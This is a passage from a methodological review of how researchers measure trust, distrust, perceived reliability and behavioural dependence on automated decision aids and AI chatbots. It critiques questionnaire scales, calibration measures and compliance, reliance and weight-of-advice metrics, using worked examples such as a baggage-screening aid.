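A two-factor model fit clearly better than a one-factor model, though its RMSEA was still poor. The seven favourable items averaged 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, with a similar drop for the car. So the scale responds to how a system behaves, but these differences in behaviour were very large. A researcher comparing aids that are right 80% and 90% of the time needs a scale that can detect much smaller differences, and this experiment does little to show whether Jian's scale can.

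The discriminant evidence is also weak. The favourable items correlated at 0.85 with a separate scale of situational trust. Scharowski and colleagues took this as a sign that the two scales measure different things, but random error would keep the correlation below 1 even if they measured the same thing, so any difference is probably small.

### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale, because ratings of how closely words related to each correlated at about −0.95 across the words. "Honesty", for example, was rated close to trust and far from distrust, and "deception" was the reverse. Different people supplied the two sets of ratings. The result shows that the words have opposite meanings, but not that someone who trusts a system a lot must distrust it very little.

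Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 across people between the trust and distrust items. They contrast this with Jian's −0.95, but the comparison is unsound because Jian's figure describes words rather than people. The −0.70 probably makes the two attitudes look more opposed than they are, because it combines answers about good and bad systems, and a bad system both lowers trust and raises distrust. The averages and standard deviations they report imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who had watched the same video.

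Other researchers have also found two factors. Spain and colleagues found two in 2008 with 60 students who used an automated aid in a monitoring task, and Wright and colleagues found two with the Army questionnaires. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports the same pattern in two samples of 270 people.

All of this evidence has the same weakness. Every distrust item in Jian's scale is unfavourable and every trust item is favourable, so the two factors might come from how people respond to the wording. For example, some people are reluctant to agree with any criticism, and some misread unfavourable statements. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that trust correlated more strongly with positive feelings (0.41) than with negative ones (−0.32), while distrust correlated more strongly with negative feelings (0.46) than with positive ones (−0.17). This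 is not entirely convincing, because a habit of agreeing with favourable words would also link the trust items to a list of positive feelings. A better test would include unfavourable statements about a lack of trust, such as "I lack confidence in the system", to see whether they group with the trust items or the distrust items.

In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, 20 people each completed four trials. Trust was significantly related to perceived reliability in all four trials, but distrust was in only one. They conclude that distrust is something more distinct. However, the trust items include "reliable" and "dependable", and this overlap with perceived reliability explains part of the relationship. With 20 people, a correlation also has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so distrust could have been moderately related to perceived reliability in the other trials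 without reaching significance.

There is also a theoretical argument for treating trust and distrust as separate dimensions. Scharowski and colleagues say that a person who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references has both high trust and high distrust. But a single dimension could also capture this if the researcher asked about poems and references separately. The case of somebody who has never used a chatbot is more persuasive, because this person has little reason to trust or distrust it, unlike somebody whom a chatbot has let down.

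A single score can hide that difference. A newcomer who averages 3 on the trust items and 2 on the distrust items gets the same overall score, 4.25, as an experienced user who averages 5 and 4.8. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of research on explainable AI, cites a study in which the factors that affected people's trust in websites differed from those that affected their distrust. If that is also true of decision aids, removing a cause of distrust may not produce trust.

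Scharowski and colleagues strongly recommend reporting two separate averages. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* keeps the single score because the 12 items have a high internal consistency of 0.94. This argument is weak because internal consistency rises with the number of items. A 12-item scale reaches 0.94 when the average correlation between items is only about 0.57, which two related groups of items can easily produce. Reporting both averages has no drawback, and readers can still combine them if they wish.

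### Answers that lean upwards

In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found that answers to the original version of Jian's scale are skewed towards positive ratings. They counted at least 100 reports that had used this version unaltered.

The order of the items is one possible reason. People first consider whether the system is deceptive, underhanded and harmful. After rejecting these descriptions, they may rate the favourable statements more generously.

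The scoring can also push results up. Someone who thinks a baggage aid is useless may still give "underhanded" a 1, because such software has no intentions to hide. Reverse-scoring turns this 1 into a 7. In Scharowski and colleagues' data, the unfavourable items scored about a point higher than the favourable ones after reverse-scoring for all four videos. The good car averaged 4.10 on the favourable items, close to the scale's midpoint of 4, but would have averaged 4.52 on all 12 items.

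An upward bias in questionnaire scores has a limited effect when researchers compare two aids with the same questionnaire, because it raises both scores. It matters more when they conclude that users "trust the system" because the average score is above 4.

Vereschak and colleagues estimated that more than half of publications alter the questionnaires they borrow. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines how researchers have used Jian's scale, warns that such changes can easily undermine a scale's validation. Some researchers write new scales for AI instead. *Human and AI Trust* (2025) describes a 16-item scale for non-experts, developed using AI that makes predictions about cancer and health. Such a scale avoids borrowed wording, but its scores are hard to compare with two decades of results from Jian's.

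### The three-item S-TIAS

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* chose the three items using answers from 540 people who had read descriptions of AI systems, such as a self-driving car or a medical app. It looked for the items that correlated best with the rest of Jian's scale and with people's intentions to use the system. It then tested the S-TIAS in two new studies, in which people read about an AI assistant and answered either the short scale or the full one.

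| | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 182 | 180 |
| What differed between descriptions | How well the assistant performed | Its integrity or fairness |
| Internal consistency | S-TIAS 0.97, full scale 0.95 | S-TIAS 0.97, full scale 0.95 |
| Higher trust in the better assistant | Yes, on both scales | Yes, on both scales |
| Weight of trust in predicting intentions | S-TIAS 0.75, full scale 0.83 | Higher for the S-TIAS than for the full scale |

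The weights are standardised regression coefficients. A weight of 0.75 means that, among people alike on the other predictors, those who scored one standard deviation higher on trust had, on average, a 0.75 standard deviation stronger intention to use the assistant. Only about 90 people answered each version of the scale in each study, so the difference between 0.75 and 0.83 could easily be chance.

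Scores on both the S-TIAS and the full scale were related to a general tendency to trust machines but not to a tendency to trust other people, which is reasonable evidence that the two scales measure much the same thing. Unfairness also affected S-TIAS scores, even though none of the scale's three items mentions integrity. A developer therefore cannot tell from a low score whether users think the assistant is inaccurate or unfair.

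The internal consistency of 0.97 across three items implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between them. People were therefore treating the statements as near repetitions of each other, which makes the high figure less impressive.

Both studies tested the S-TIAS against intentions to rely on the assistant, not against observed dependence. Participants received no advice that they could follow or reject. They rated statements such as "I can trust the AI assistant" and then, in the same survey, statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". Someone who liked the description of the assistant could agree with all of them without distinguishing trust from intention. Choosing items partly because they correlated with intentions makes the scale even more likely to predict intentions, and makes it harder to argue that the scale measures something separate from them. Experiments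 that record behaviour are needed to test how well trust scores predict what people do.

### One question many times, or many questions once

Trust can change with every piece of advice, but a long questionnaire at the end of an experiment measures only the final level. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people each completed 40 trials of a memory task with a decision aid and marked their trust on a line after every trial. How much they adjusted their trust depended partly on whether the trial turned out well or badly. Using Jian's 12-item scale each time would have required 480 answers per person and might have changed how people used the aid, although even a single question could do that.

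Repeating a question also reduces random error. If 60% of the variation in a single rating reflects real differences between people, averaging ten ratings raises that share to 6 / 6.4, or 94%, provided that trust stays the same and the errors are unrelated. But the main reason to ask ten times is to see whether trust changes, and averaging the ratings hides any change.

Repeating a question does not correct a misunderstanding of it. Someone who takes "How much do you trust the aid?" to mean "How often is it right?" will probably do so on all 40 trials. With a longer scale, that person also responds to other statements, and the researcher can check whether the answers are consistent with each other and report distrust separately. A longer scale is therefore better for comparing the attitudes of different groups of users at a single point in time.

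Kohn and colleagues describe an even lighter method, in which people report only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same since they last answered. It suits a fast task, but it doesn't measure how much they trusted the aid to begin with, so two people who both report three increases may trust it to very different degrees. Giving a full trust scale before and after the task would supply the missing levels. It would also help check the quick answers, since the score of someone who mostly reported increases should rise.

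## How is perceived reliability measured, and how accurate is it?

Trust questionnaires often include an item or two about reliability, but researchers can also ask users directly to estimate an aid's reliability, then compare the estimate with the true figure. The comparison is fair only if the user and the researcher mean the same thing by the percentage, and if the user has seen enough of the aid's performance to know how reliable it is.

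### Ways of asking

Many researchers ask people for a single estimate of an aid's overall reliability. In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) had people use a collision warning system for an hour and then estimate its reliability as a percentage. Other researchers ask how likely the aid is to be right on the next case. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) had people classify ships with an aid's help and, after each ship, give the probability that the aid would classify the next one correctly. If an aid has recently got worse, its chance of being right on the next case is lower than its average reliability over the past hour.

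Researchers can also ask for separate estimates for alarms and clearances, or show people one piece of advice and ask how likely it is to be right. *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality* (Oduor, 2006) used the reliability items from Madsen and Gregor's trust scale instead of asking for a percentage. Researchers can use such ratings to compare how reliable two aids seem, but not to check whether either impression is accurate.

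With a percentage, accuracy is easy to define:

calibration error = estimated reliability − true reliability

A user who estimates that an aid is right 70% of the time, when it is right 84% of the time, has a calibration error of −14 points. Group averages can hide errors. If half the users say 74% and half say 94%, the average error is zero, although everyone is off by 10 points. The average size of the errors, ignoring their direction, is therefore also worth reporting.

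The baggage aid from the earlier example shows how much depends on the question.

| What the user is asked about | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| All the aid's decisions | 168 of 200 (84%) |
| Its alarms | 32 of 56 (57%) |
| Its clearances | 136 of 144 (94%) |
| The banned items it ought to flag | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| All its decisions except correct clearances | 32 of 64 (50%) |

A screener who answers 57% and one who answers 84% may both be right, because the first is thinking about alarms and the second about all 200 bags. A researcher who wanted the overall figure would wrongly conclude that the first screener had underestimated the aid by 27 points. It would be better to ask what percentage of the flagged bags contained a banned item, or what percentage of all the aid's decisions were correct.

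The last row leaves out correct silences. Sanchez notes that some researchers do this when they calculate an aid's reliability, partly because nobody knows how long a correct silence has to last to affect people as much as a correct alarm. His warning system was right in 229 of 240 fifteen-second periods, or 95.4%, but in 179 of those 229 it was silent because there was nothing to avoid. Without these silences, it was right in 50 of 61 periods, or 82%. Most of his participants gave estimates below 95.4%, and some of them may have left out correct silences too.

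Separate estimates can also reveal errors that cancel out in an overall average. Suppose a screener believes that the baggage aid's alarms are right 94% of the time and its clearances 80%. Over 200 bags, these estimates average 84%, so her overall calibration error is zero. But she overestimates the alarms by 37 points and underestimates the clearances by 14. She would expect about 29 banned items among the cleared bags, but there are only 8.

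### How much can a user learn from 20 cases?

Suppose an aid is right in 16 of its first 20 cases, and the user learns the correct answer each time. If the researcher asks how often the aid was right in those 20 cases, the accurate response is 80%. If the researcher asks how often it will be right over thousands of similar cases, the user has to infer the rate, because an aid that is right 70% or 90% of the time could easily have the same record.

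Bayes' rule shows what the user can reasonably infer. Start with a uniform prior, which means that before seeing any cases the user considers every reliability from 0% to 100% equally likely. The chance that an aid with reliability *p* gets 16 cases right and 4 wrong is proportional to

*p*¹⁶ × (1 − *p*)⁴

This is largest when *p* is 80%, but it is also fairly large for values some way above and below. Averaging all the possible values of *p*, with more weight on those that make the record more likely, gives

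(16 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 17/22 = 77%

There is a 95% probability that the aid's true reliability is between about 58% and 92%.

| What the user has seen | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 decisions correct | 77% | 58% to 92% |
| 160 of 200 decisions correct | 80% | 74% to 85% |
| 3 of 6 alarms correct | 50% | 18% to 82% |

The last row matters when estimates for alarms and clearances are needed separately. The baggage aid raises only five or six alarms in 20 bags, so after 20 bags a screener knows very little about how often its alarms are right.

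The user's prior beliefs also affect the estimate. Suppose one user has heard good things about the aid and gives them the same weight as seeing it get 18 of 20 earlier cases right. After it answers 16 of the next 20 correctly, her best estimate is 34/40, or 85%, while the user with the uniform prior estimates 77%. If the aid's true reliability is 84%, her estimate is 1 point too high and his is 7 points too low, though neither reasoned incorrectly.

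A large group can misjudge an aid's reliability on average even if nobody in it is biased. Suppose many people start with a uniform prior, and each sees a different 20 cases from an aid that is right 84% of the time. On average they will see 16.8 correct answers, so their average estimate should be 17.8/22, or 81%. A researcher might report that people underestimate automation's reliability by 3 points, even though they all reasoned perfectly from the few cases they saw. The effect shrinks as people see more cases. Over the 240 periods in Sanchez's experiment, it would lower the average estimate by less than half a point, so it can explain little of the underestimation he found.

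To find out whether people's estimates of reliability are biased, researchers should compare them with what those people could have concluded from the cases they saw. The aid's programmed reliability is a poor substitute, especially when a computer picks the errors at random. In 30 cases from an aid programmed to be right 80% of the time, one participant might see 3 errors and another 9.

### When reliability changes

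Hutchinson and colleagues ran two experiments in which students each classified 160 ships. In one, the aid's reliability switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships for two groups, one starting at 95% and the other at 55%, and stayed at 75% for a third. In the other experiment, the researchers told everyone that the aid had been right 90% of the time in the past, and its reliability was 90% for the first 40 ships. It then fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for the next 40, depending on the group, and returned to 90% for the last 80.

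On average, the students' estimates moved in the same direction as the aid's reliability but lagged behind and did not fully catch up. A period of low reliability kept estimates down even after reliability had recovered. The estimates also depended heavily on whether the aid had just been right or wrong.

The lasting effect of a bad spell may be reasonable. In the group with the largest drop, the aid was right for 120 of the 160 ships. A student who gave every ship equal weight would have ended with an estimate of 75%, which is 15 points below the aid's reliability at that stage. The students also could not know whether the aid would get worse again.

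A simple model of learning, the delta rule, shows why no way of updating an estimate works well in all conditions:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (latest result − old estimate)

The latest result counts as 100% if the aid was right and 0% if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. With α at 0.1, a user whose estimate is 80% will lower it to 72% after an error or raise it to 82% after a correct answer. If an aid's reliability falls from 95% to 55%, the estimate of a user with a learning rate of 0.1 will fall, on average, to about 69% after ten cases and 56% after 40. A user with a learning rate of 0.02 will still be at about 73% after 40 cases. But the fast learner's estimate also fluctuates more when reliability is constant. If reliability stays at 80%, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 9 points, compared with 4 for the slow learner. A single estimate from a fast learner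 therefore depends a lot on the aid's last few results.

The students' reactions to the aid's latest result are harder to defend. The experimenters had fixed the number of errors in each block of ten ships, so after an error the aid was slightly more likely to get the next ship right. Students who lowered their estimates after an error were therefore changing them in the wrong direction. But they didn't know about the blocks, and outside the laboratory an error may be the first sign of a fault.

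The slider students used to give their estimates may also have affected the results. It returned to 50% before each estimate, and people's judgements often stay too close to a starting value, an effect called anchoring. This would make students seem to underestimate an aid that was right 90% of the time and overestimate one that was right 30% of the time. Having them type a number into an empty box would avoid the problem.

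After a period of low reliability, the students' estimates also diverged from how often they accepted the aid's advice. The mismatch in Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang's 2001 study was of the same kind. They called the estimates "subjective trust", but their result concerns perceived reliability and behaviour. A gap between those two is less surprising than a gap between trust and behaviour, because people also consider how well they would do without the aid.

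### Trust and estimates recorded together

Sanchez asked about trust and perceived reliability separately. His main experiment had 120 participants, half of them aged 18 to 24 and half aged 65 to 75. They operated a simulated farm vehicle with a warning system that alerted them to deer. They could check for deer themselves by holding down a key, but could not steer while they did so. For half the participants the system gave ten false alarms and missed one deer, and for the other half it missed ten deer and gave one false alarm. Depending on the participant, the errors came throughout the hour, only in the first 30 minutes or only in the last 30. At the end, participants answered two questions about trust on a scale from 1 to 7 and estimated the system's reliability as a percentage.

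| Comparison | Trust | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly false alarms, compared with mostly misses | Higher | No significant difference |
| Errors in the second half, compared with the first | Lower | Lower overall, but not among younger adults |
| Older adults, compared with younger | Higher overall | Higher overall |

Both versions of the system were right 95.4% of the time, and Sanchez set the same penalty for failing to deal with a miss as for failing to deal with a false alarm, so it makes sense that the type of error did not affect estimates much. But people whose system mostly missed deer had to keep checking while it was silent, which was most of the time, and this may be why they trusted it less. An overall percentage could not have reflected that difference. The type of error may affect estimates more in other tasks, though. Sanchez describes a 2003 drone simulation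 by Dixon and Wickens in which two aids were both right 67% of the time, but people thought the one that gave false alarms was more reliable than the one that missed things.

Timing may have had this effect because people give more weight to recent errors, or because half an hour of perfect performance raised their expectations and made the later errors more disappointing. Some participants may also have taken "reliability" to mean how well the system was working by the end. It was right about 91% of the time in the half with the errors and 100% in the other half, so these participants would have been correct to give a lower figure if the errors came late.

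Trust ratings and estimates correlated at 0.54, so each accounts for about 29% of the variation in the other. Sanchez's table of correlations marks the relationship as significant, although he writes in his discussion that it was not, apparently by mistake.

The estimates were barely related to how often people checked for deer (a correlation of −0.13, which could easily be chance). This may be partly because people were asked for an overall percentage, which doesn't separate the reliability of alarms from that of silences. When most of the system's errors were false alarms, its alarms were right 83% of the time and its silences 99%. When most were missed deer, the figures were 98% and 95%. Two people who both put its reliability at 95% could therefore have good reasons to behave differently, one checking mainly during alarms and the other mainly during silences. Twenty young men who had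 operated real farm vehicles checked the alarms more often than 20 students did, although the two groups gave similar estimates.

Overall estimates can also be insensitive to an aid's actual reliability. Sanchez describes an earlier experiment, which he ran with Fisk and Rogers in 2004, where younger adults' estimates did not differ between an aid that was right 80% of the time and one that was right 60%.

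Yu, Taib and colleagues, in *Trust and Reliance Based on System Accuracy* (2016), found that people could distinguish aids whose accuracy differed by only 10 percentage points, though the study measured trust rather than perceived reliability. The 22 participants decided whether drinking glasses were faulty, using only an aid's advice. Each participant used four aids that were 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% accurate, for 30 glasses each. They learned the truth about each glass and then rated their trust in the aid from 1 to 7. By the end of the 30 glasses, the aids ranked in the same order by average trust as by accuracy.

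Yu and colleagues conclude that users correctly perceive a system's accuracy, but the ratings show only that people put the aids in roughly the right order, not that their estimates were calibrated. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings to a 0-to-1 range, so the final average of 0.33 for the worst aid does not mean that people thought it was right 33% of the time. Someone whose ratings ran from 5 to 7 could get the same rescaled score as someone who used the whole scale. People did use the scale differently. When Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues (2018) divided the same participants into two groups in *Do I Trust a Machine?*, ratings varied more in one group than in the other.

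Trust in the worst aid fell, but people still followed its advice about 90% of the time or more. That was sensible, because they had no other information about the glasses.

### Judging one answer at a time

An overall estimate of reliability is of limited use to someone deciding whether to believe a particular answer from a chatbot. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that individual answers from three language models were correct. Each person saw 40 exam or trivia questions, each with a model's answer and usually an explanation. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned internally to its answer, which participants never saw.

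With many separate judgements, researchers can measure two kinds of accuracy. One is measured by the expected calibration error. Researchers group judgements with similar stated probabilities and find the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of correct answers. They then average the sizes of the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The screener who said 94% for alarms and 80% for clearances had an overall error of zero but an expected calibration error of 21 points.

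The other measure is discrimination, or how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. A screener who says 84% for every bag is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. If she says 57% for each alarm and 94% for each clearance, her AUC rises to 0.78, counting ties as half.

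| Model and questions | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of users' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Users were only slightly better than chance at recognising which answers were right, although the models' internal probabilities were a much better guide. Users also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, users' expected calibration error was about 29 points, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

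The researchers' choice of questions may partly explain the overestimation. They wanted a roughly even spread of model confidence, so they included many questions that were difficult for the models, and the three models got only 55%, 50% and 63% right. A participant who knew from everyday use that a chatbot was right about 80% of the time, and expected the same here, would have overestimated its accuracy by 17 to 30 points. Participants' poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is harder to explain this way, because expecting too much of a chatbot raises estimates for both.

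Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The words used to express certainty also had a strong effect, and "I am not sure" lowered people's estimates. Calibration and discrimination were both better when the researchers analysed only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. This suggests that chatbots could help users by expressing doubt when their internal confidence is low. However, the matched wording did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, because they knew too little about the subjects to improve on an answer they doubted.

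These models are now old. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that newer models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Wording that matched such a model's confidence would therefore pass some of that miscalibration on to users. Moore studied the models' confidence, not people's judgements of their answers, so the results don't show whether users still overestimate chatbots. As models improve, users could even start to underestimate them. A user who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right overestimates a model that gets 55% of questions right by 25 points, but underestimates one that gets 90% right by 10 points.

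## How is dependence measured from behaviour?

Researchers can calculate several measures of dependence from a record of what people do with an aid's advice, and these measures can give quite different results for the same person. The table lists seven. The rows for agreement, compliance and reliance use the example of a screener working with the 200-bag aid, who acts on 42 of its 56 alarms and accepts 137 of its 144 clearances.

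| Measure | Formula | Worked value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all cases | 179 ÷ 200 = 0.895 | Includes agreement that would have happened without the aid |
| Switch rate | Changes to the advice ÷ cases where the first answer differed from it | 20 ÷ 50 = 0.40 | Needs a first answer, and often rests on few cases |
| Compliance | Alarms acted on ÷ all alarms | 42 ÷ 56 = 0.75 | Includes items the user would have spotted anyway |
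| Reliance (narrow sense) | Clearances accepted ÷ all clearances | 137 ÷ 144 = 0.95 | Does not show whether the user checked first |
| Weight of advice | (Final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer) | (65 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.25 | An average can hide very different habits |
| Use rate | Cases with the aid switched on ÷ cases where it was available | 120 ÷ 200 = 0.60 | People can switch an aid on and then ignore it |
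| Checking rate | Pieces of advice checked ÷ pieces the user could have checked | 36 ÷ 144 = 0.25 | People check for reasons other than distrust |

### Agreement and influence

The agreement rate is the easiest measure to calculate, because it needs only the advice and the final decision. But people can agree with an aid while ignoring it. Suppose a screener never looks at the aid's output and judges 80% of bags correctly. The aid judges 84% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will both be right on about 67% of bags and both wrong on about 3%, so her decisions will match the advice about 70% of the time even though it has no effect on her.

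Researchers can test whether advice changes people's minds with a two-step workflow, in which people give a first answer, see the advice and then give a final answer. They calculate the switch rate only from cases where the first answer differed from the advice. Here are two users who each see 200 cases.

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| First answer already matched the advice | 150 | 110 |
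| First answer differed | 50 | 90 |
| Switched to the advice | 20 | 36 |
| Switch rate | 40% | 40% |
| Final answer matched the advice | 170 (85%) | 146 (73%) |

A researcher who recorded only the final answers would think that the first user depended on the aid more. In fact both users gave way equally often when they disagreed with it, and the advice changed more of the second user's answers. The 12-point gap comes entirely from how often they would have agreed with the aid anyway. (The table assumes that neither user abandoned a first answer that the aid supported.)

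The switch rate also has problems. In an experiment with 20 cases, a user whose first answer matches the advice 15 times has only five disagreements, so one more switch raises the rate by 20 percentage points. The disagreements are also unlikely to be typical, since people and aids probably disagree most on hard cases. And some people would change their answer on a second look even without advice. To check for this, Love and colleagues gave no advice in a fifth of their trials and asked for a second answer.

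Readers also need to check what a study means by "compliance". Kohn and colleagues note that some researchers use it for any agreement with a system's recommendations, while others count only cases where the person had first chosen something else. The second usage is close to the switch rate, and neither is what Meyer meant by the word.

### Compliance and reliance

In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer first suggested that compliance and reliance might be separate responses to warnings. He developed the idea in his 2004 paper. An agreement rate combines the two, so it can hide large differences in each. The screener in the first table agrees with the aid on 179 bags. A colleague who acts on all 56 alarms but accepts only 123 of the 144 clearances also agrees on 179. Her compliance is 1.00 and her reliance 0.85, compared with the screener's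 0.75 and 0.95. She opens 77 bags and he opens 49, so passengers are likely to wait longer when she is screening.

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, used both measures in a realistic task. Professional airport screeners and students looked for guns and knives in 265 X-ray images, half of which contained a weapon. Half of each group had an aid that was right 75% of the time. It sometimes raised false alarms or pointed to the wrong object, but it never missed a weapon.

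| | Professional screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 76% | 58% |
| Reliance | 96% | 88% |
| Average trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.95 |

The professionals complied and relied more than the students, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The researchers suggest that this was because experience helped the professionals judge how reliable the aid was. The two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly.

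The results from participants who worked without the aid suggest a simpler explanation, that people would have passed most of the bags the aid cleared even without its advice. Their average detection scores imply that the professionals passed about 94% of harmless bags and the students about 89%. The aid never missed a weapon, so every bag it cleared was harmless. Professionals who ignored the aid completely would therefore have had a reliance score of about 94%, and students about 89%, almost the same as the scores in the table.

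A similar calculation suggests that, without the aid, professionals would have rejected about 60% of the bags it flagged and students about 40%. The alarms therefore seem to have raised rejections by similar amounts, 16 percentage points for professionals and 18 for students. Most of the difference in compliance may be because professionals are better at finding weapons. These are rough figures from groups of 15, and the compliance and reliance scores exclude three professionals who never switched the aid on. Still, compliance and reliance are much easier to interpret if the researcher subtracts what people do without an aid.

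### Do false alarms and misses have separate effects?

If people respond as Meyer thinks they should, false alarms will lower only compliance and misses will lower only reliance. Sanchez's experiment with the deer warning system fits this pattern. According to Mayer and colleagues, people whose system gave false alarms almost always relied on it but almost never complied, and people whose system missed deer did the opposite.

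*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found a less clear-cut result. In the study, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge moved outside a permitted range, which counted as a system failure, and the student had to press a key. One group had no aid, and three had aids that announced failures aloud. The compliance and reliance figures below are averages of the reported agreement rates for correct and incorrect advice, weighted by the number of trials.

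| Aid | Failures announced | False alarms | Compliance | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

These figures match Meyer's account closely. False alarms lowered compliance and left reliance almost unchanged, while misses lowered only reliance.

But Dixon and colleagues also measured reliance by how well students controlled the ball with the joystick while the aid was silent. Students who relied on the aid could ignore the gauge during silences and concentrate on the ball, so poor control suggested that they were watching the gauge. By this measure, false alarms did reduce reliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms controlled the ball significantly worse during silences than those with the perfect aid. Their average error was 243, compared with 182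 for students whose aid missed failures, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that compliance and reliance are not entirely independent.

Both results can be right because the two measures record different things. A student who does not believe the aid's silence, checks the gauge and finds nothing wrong will give the same answer as the aid. That answer counts as reliance on the aid, although the student relied on the gauge. Likewise, a screener who closely examines every bag the aid has cleared before letting it through could have a reliance score of nearly 1. Recording only the final decision therefore does not show whether an aid saves people work.

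The joystick result has another possible explanation. The aid that gave false alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, and only 40 of those alarms were correct. The permitted range also changed every trial, and reading the gauge took some mental arithmetic. Students might therefore have started reading the gauge before the alarm so they could judge it when it came. In that case, they watched the gauge during the silence because they doubted the coming alarm, not because they doubted the silence. An aid that sounded less often would help separate these explanations.

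The type of aid also limits what the experiment can show about ordinary warning systems. Each imperfect aid made only one kind of error, and Dixon and colleagues told the students which kind to expect. The baggage aid makes both kinds. If its manufacturer lowered the threshold for an alarm, it would miss fewer weapons but raise more false alarms. Under Meyer's account, screeners could then reasonably spend less time on cleared bags. If false alarms also make people doubt the aid when it gives no alarm, the time spent on those bags would fall by less.

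### Advice in the form of a number

When an aid estimates a price, a date or a percentage, people can move their own estimate part of the way towards the aid's. Psychologists study this with the judge-advisor method, which they first developed for advice from other people. The "judge" makes an estimate, sees the advisor's estimate and then makes a final one. Weight of advice measures how far the judge moved towards the advisor's estimate. It is 0 for someone who keeps the first estimate, 1 for someone who adopts the advice and 0.5 for someone who stops halfway. According to Love and colleagues, studies typically report an average of about 0.3.

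An average weight of 0.3 can come from different behaviour. One person might move 30% of the way towards the advice every time, while another might adopt it completely in 30% of cases and ignore it in the rest. Soll and Larrick raised this problem in 2009. They plotted the individual weights and found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1, which suggested that people switched between ignoring the advice, averaging it with their own estimate and adopting it. The difference matters because a large error in the advice would slightly distort all the first person's answers, but would ruin some of the second person's and leave the rest unaffected.

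Love and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a task that 89 people repeated many times. Participants saw blue and orange dots, used a slider to estimate the proportion of each colour, saw a computer's recommendation and then answered again. They learned the correct proportion after every trial. The recommendations were within 1.5 percentage points of the truth at first, then only within 10 points, and finally within 1.5 points again.

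| Phase | Average error of first answers | Average error of advice | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 3.06 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Less accurate advice | 2.91 | 5.00 | 0.32 |
| Accurate advice again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

Participants gave the advice less weight when it got worse, and the weight only partly recovered afterwards. Their own first answers had improved a little by the last phase, which could justify giving the advice less weight. But their final answers were less accurate than in the first phase, so practice cannot explain the whole drop.

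The individual weights at first showed peaks at 0 and 1 again because of how they were scored. Researchers commonly change weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1, and 26% of the responses in this experiment fell outside that range. Love and colleagues think many of these were slips of the mouse. If a person's first answer is 50.0%, the advice is 50.4% and the final answer is 50.6%, the weight is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, although the person overshot the advice by only 0.2 percentage points. When the first answer equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and gives no weight.

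The same problem probably doesn't explain Soll and Larrick's peaks. Only 4.6% of their responses fell outside the range, while the peaks at 0 and 1 together made up about 20%. Their participants also answered varied questions without feedback after each one, so they may have had more reason to change strategy between questions.

To reduce the effect of small slips, Love and colleagues suggest plotting how far each person moved against how far away the advice was, and using the slope of the best straight line. Suppose somebody moves 0.6 points towards advice that is 0.4 points away, then 3 points towards advice that is 10 points away. The two weights are 1.5 and 0.3, with an average of 0.9. A line through the origin gives

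(0.6 × 0.4 + 3 × 10) / (0.4² + 10²) = 0.30

which is a much better description, because most of what we know about this person comes from the second case.

Love and colleagues compared the straight line with two curves, one for people who give distant advice more weight and one for people who give it less. The straight line was the best model for 63 people in the first phase and 50 in the last, but for only 36 in both. They conclude that averaging was the most common strategy. But none of the three models represents a person who alternates between adopting and ignoring advice, so the evidence against that pattern comes from the plots, not the formal comparison. A study that reports weight of advice should show the distribution for individual people as well as the average.

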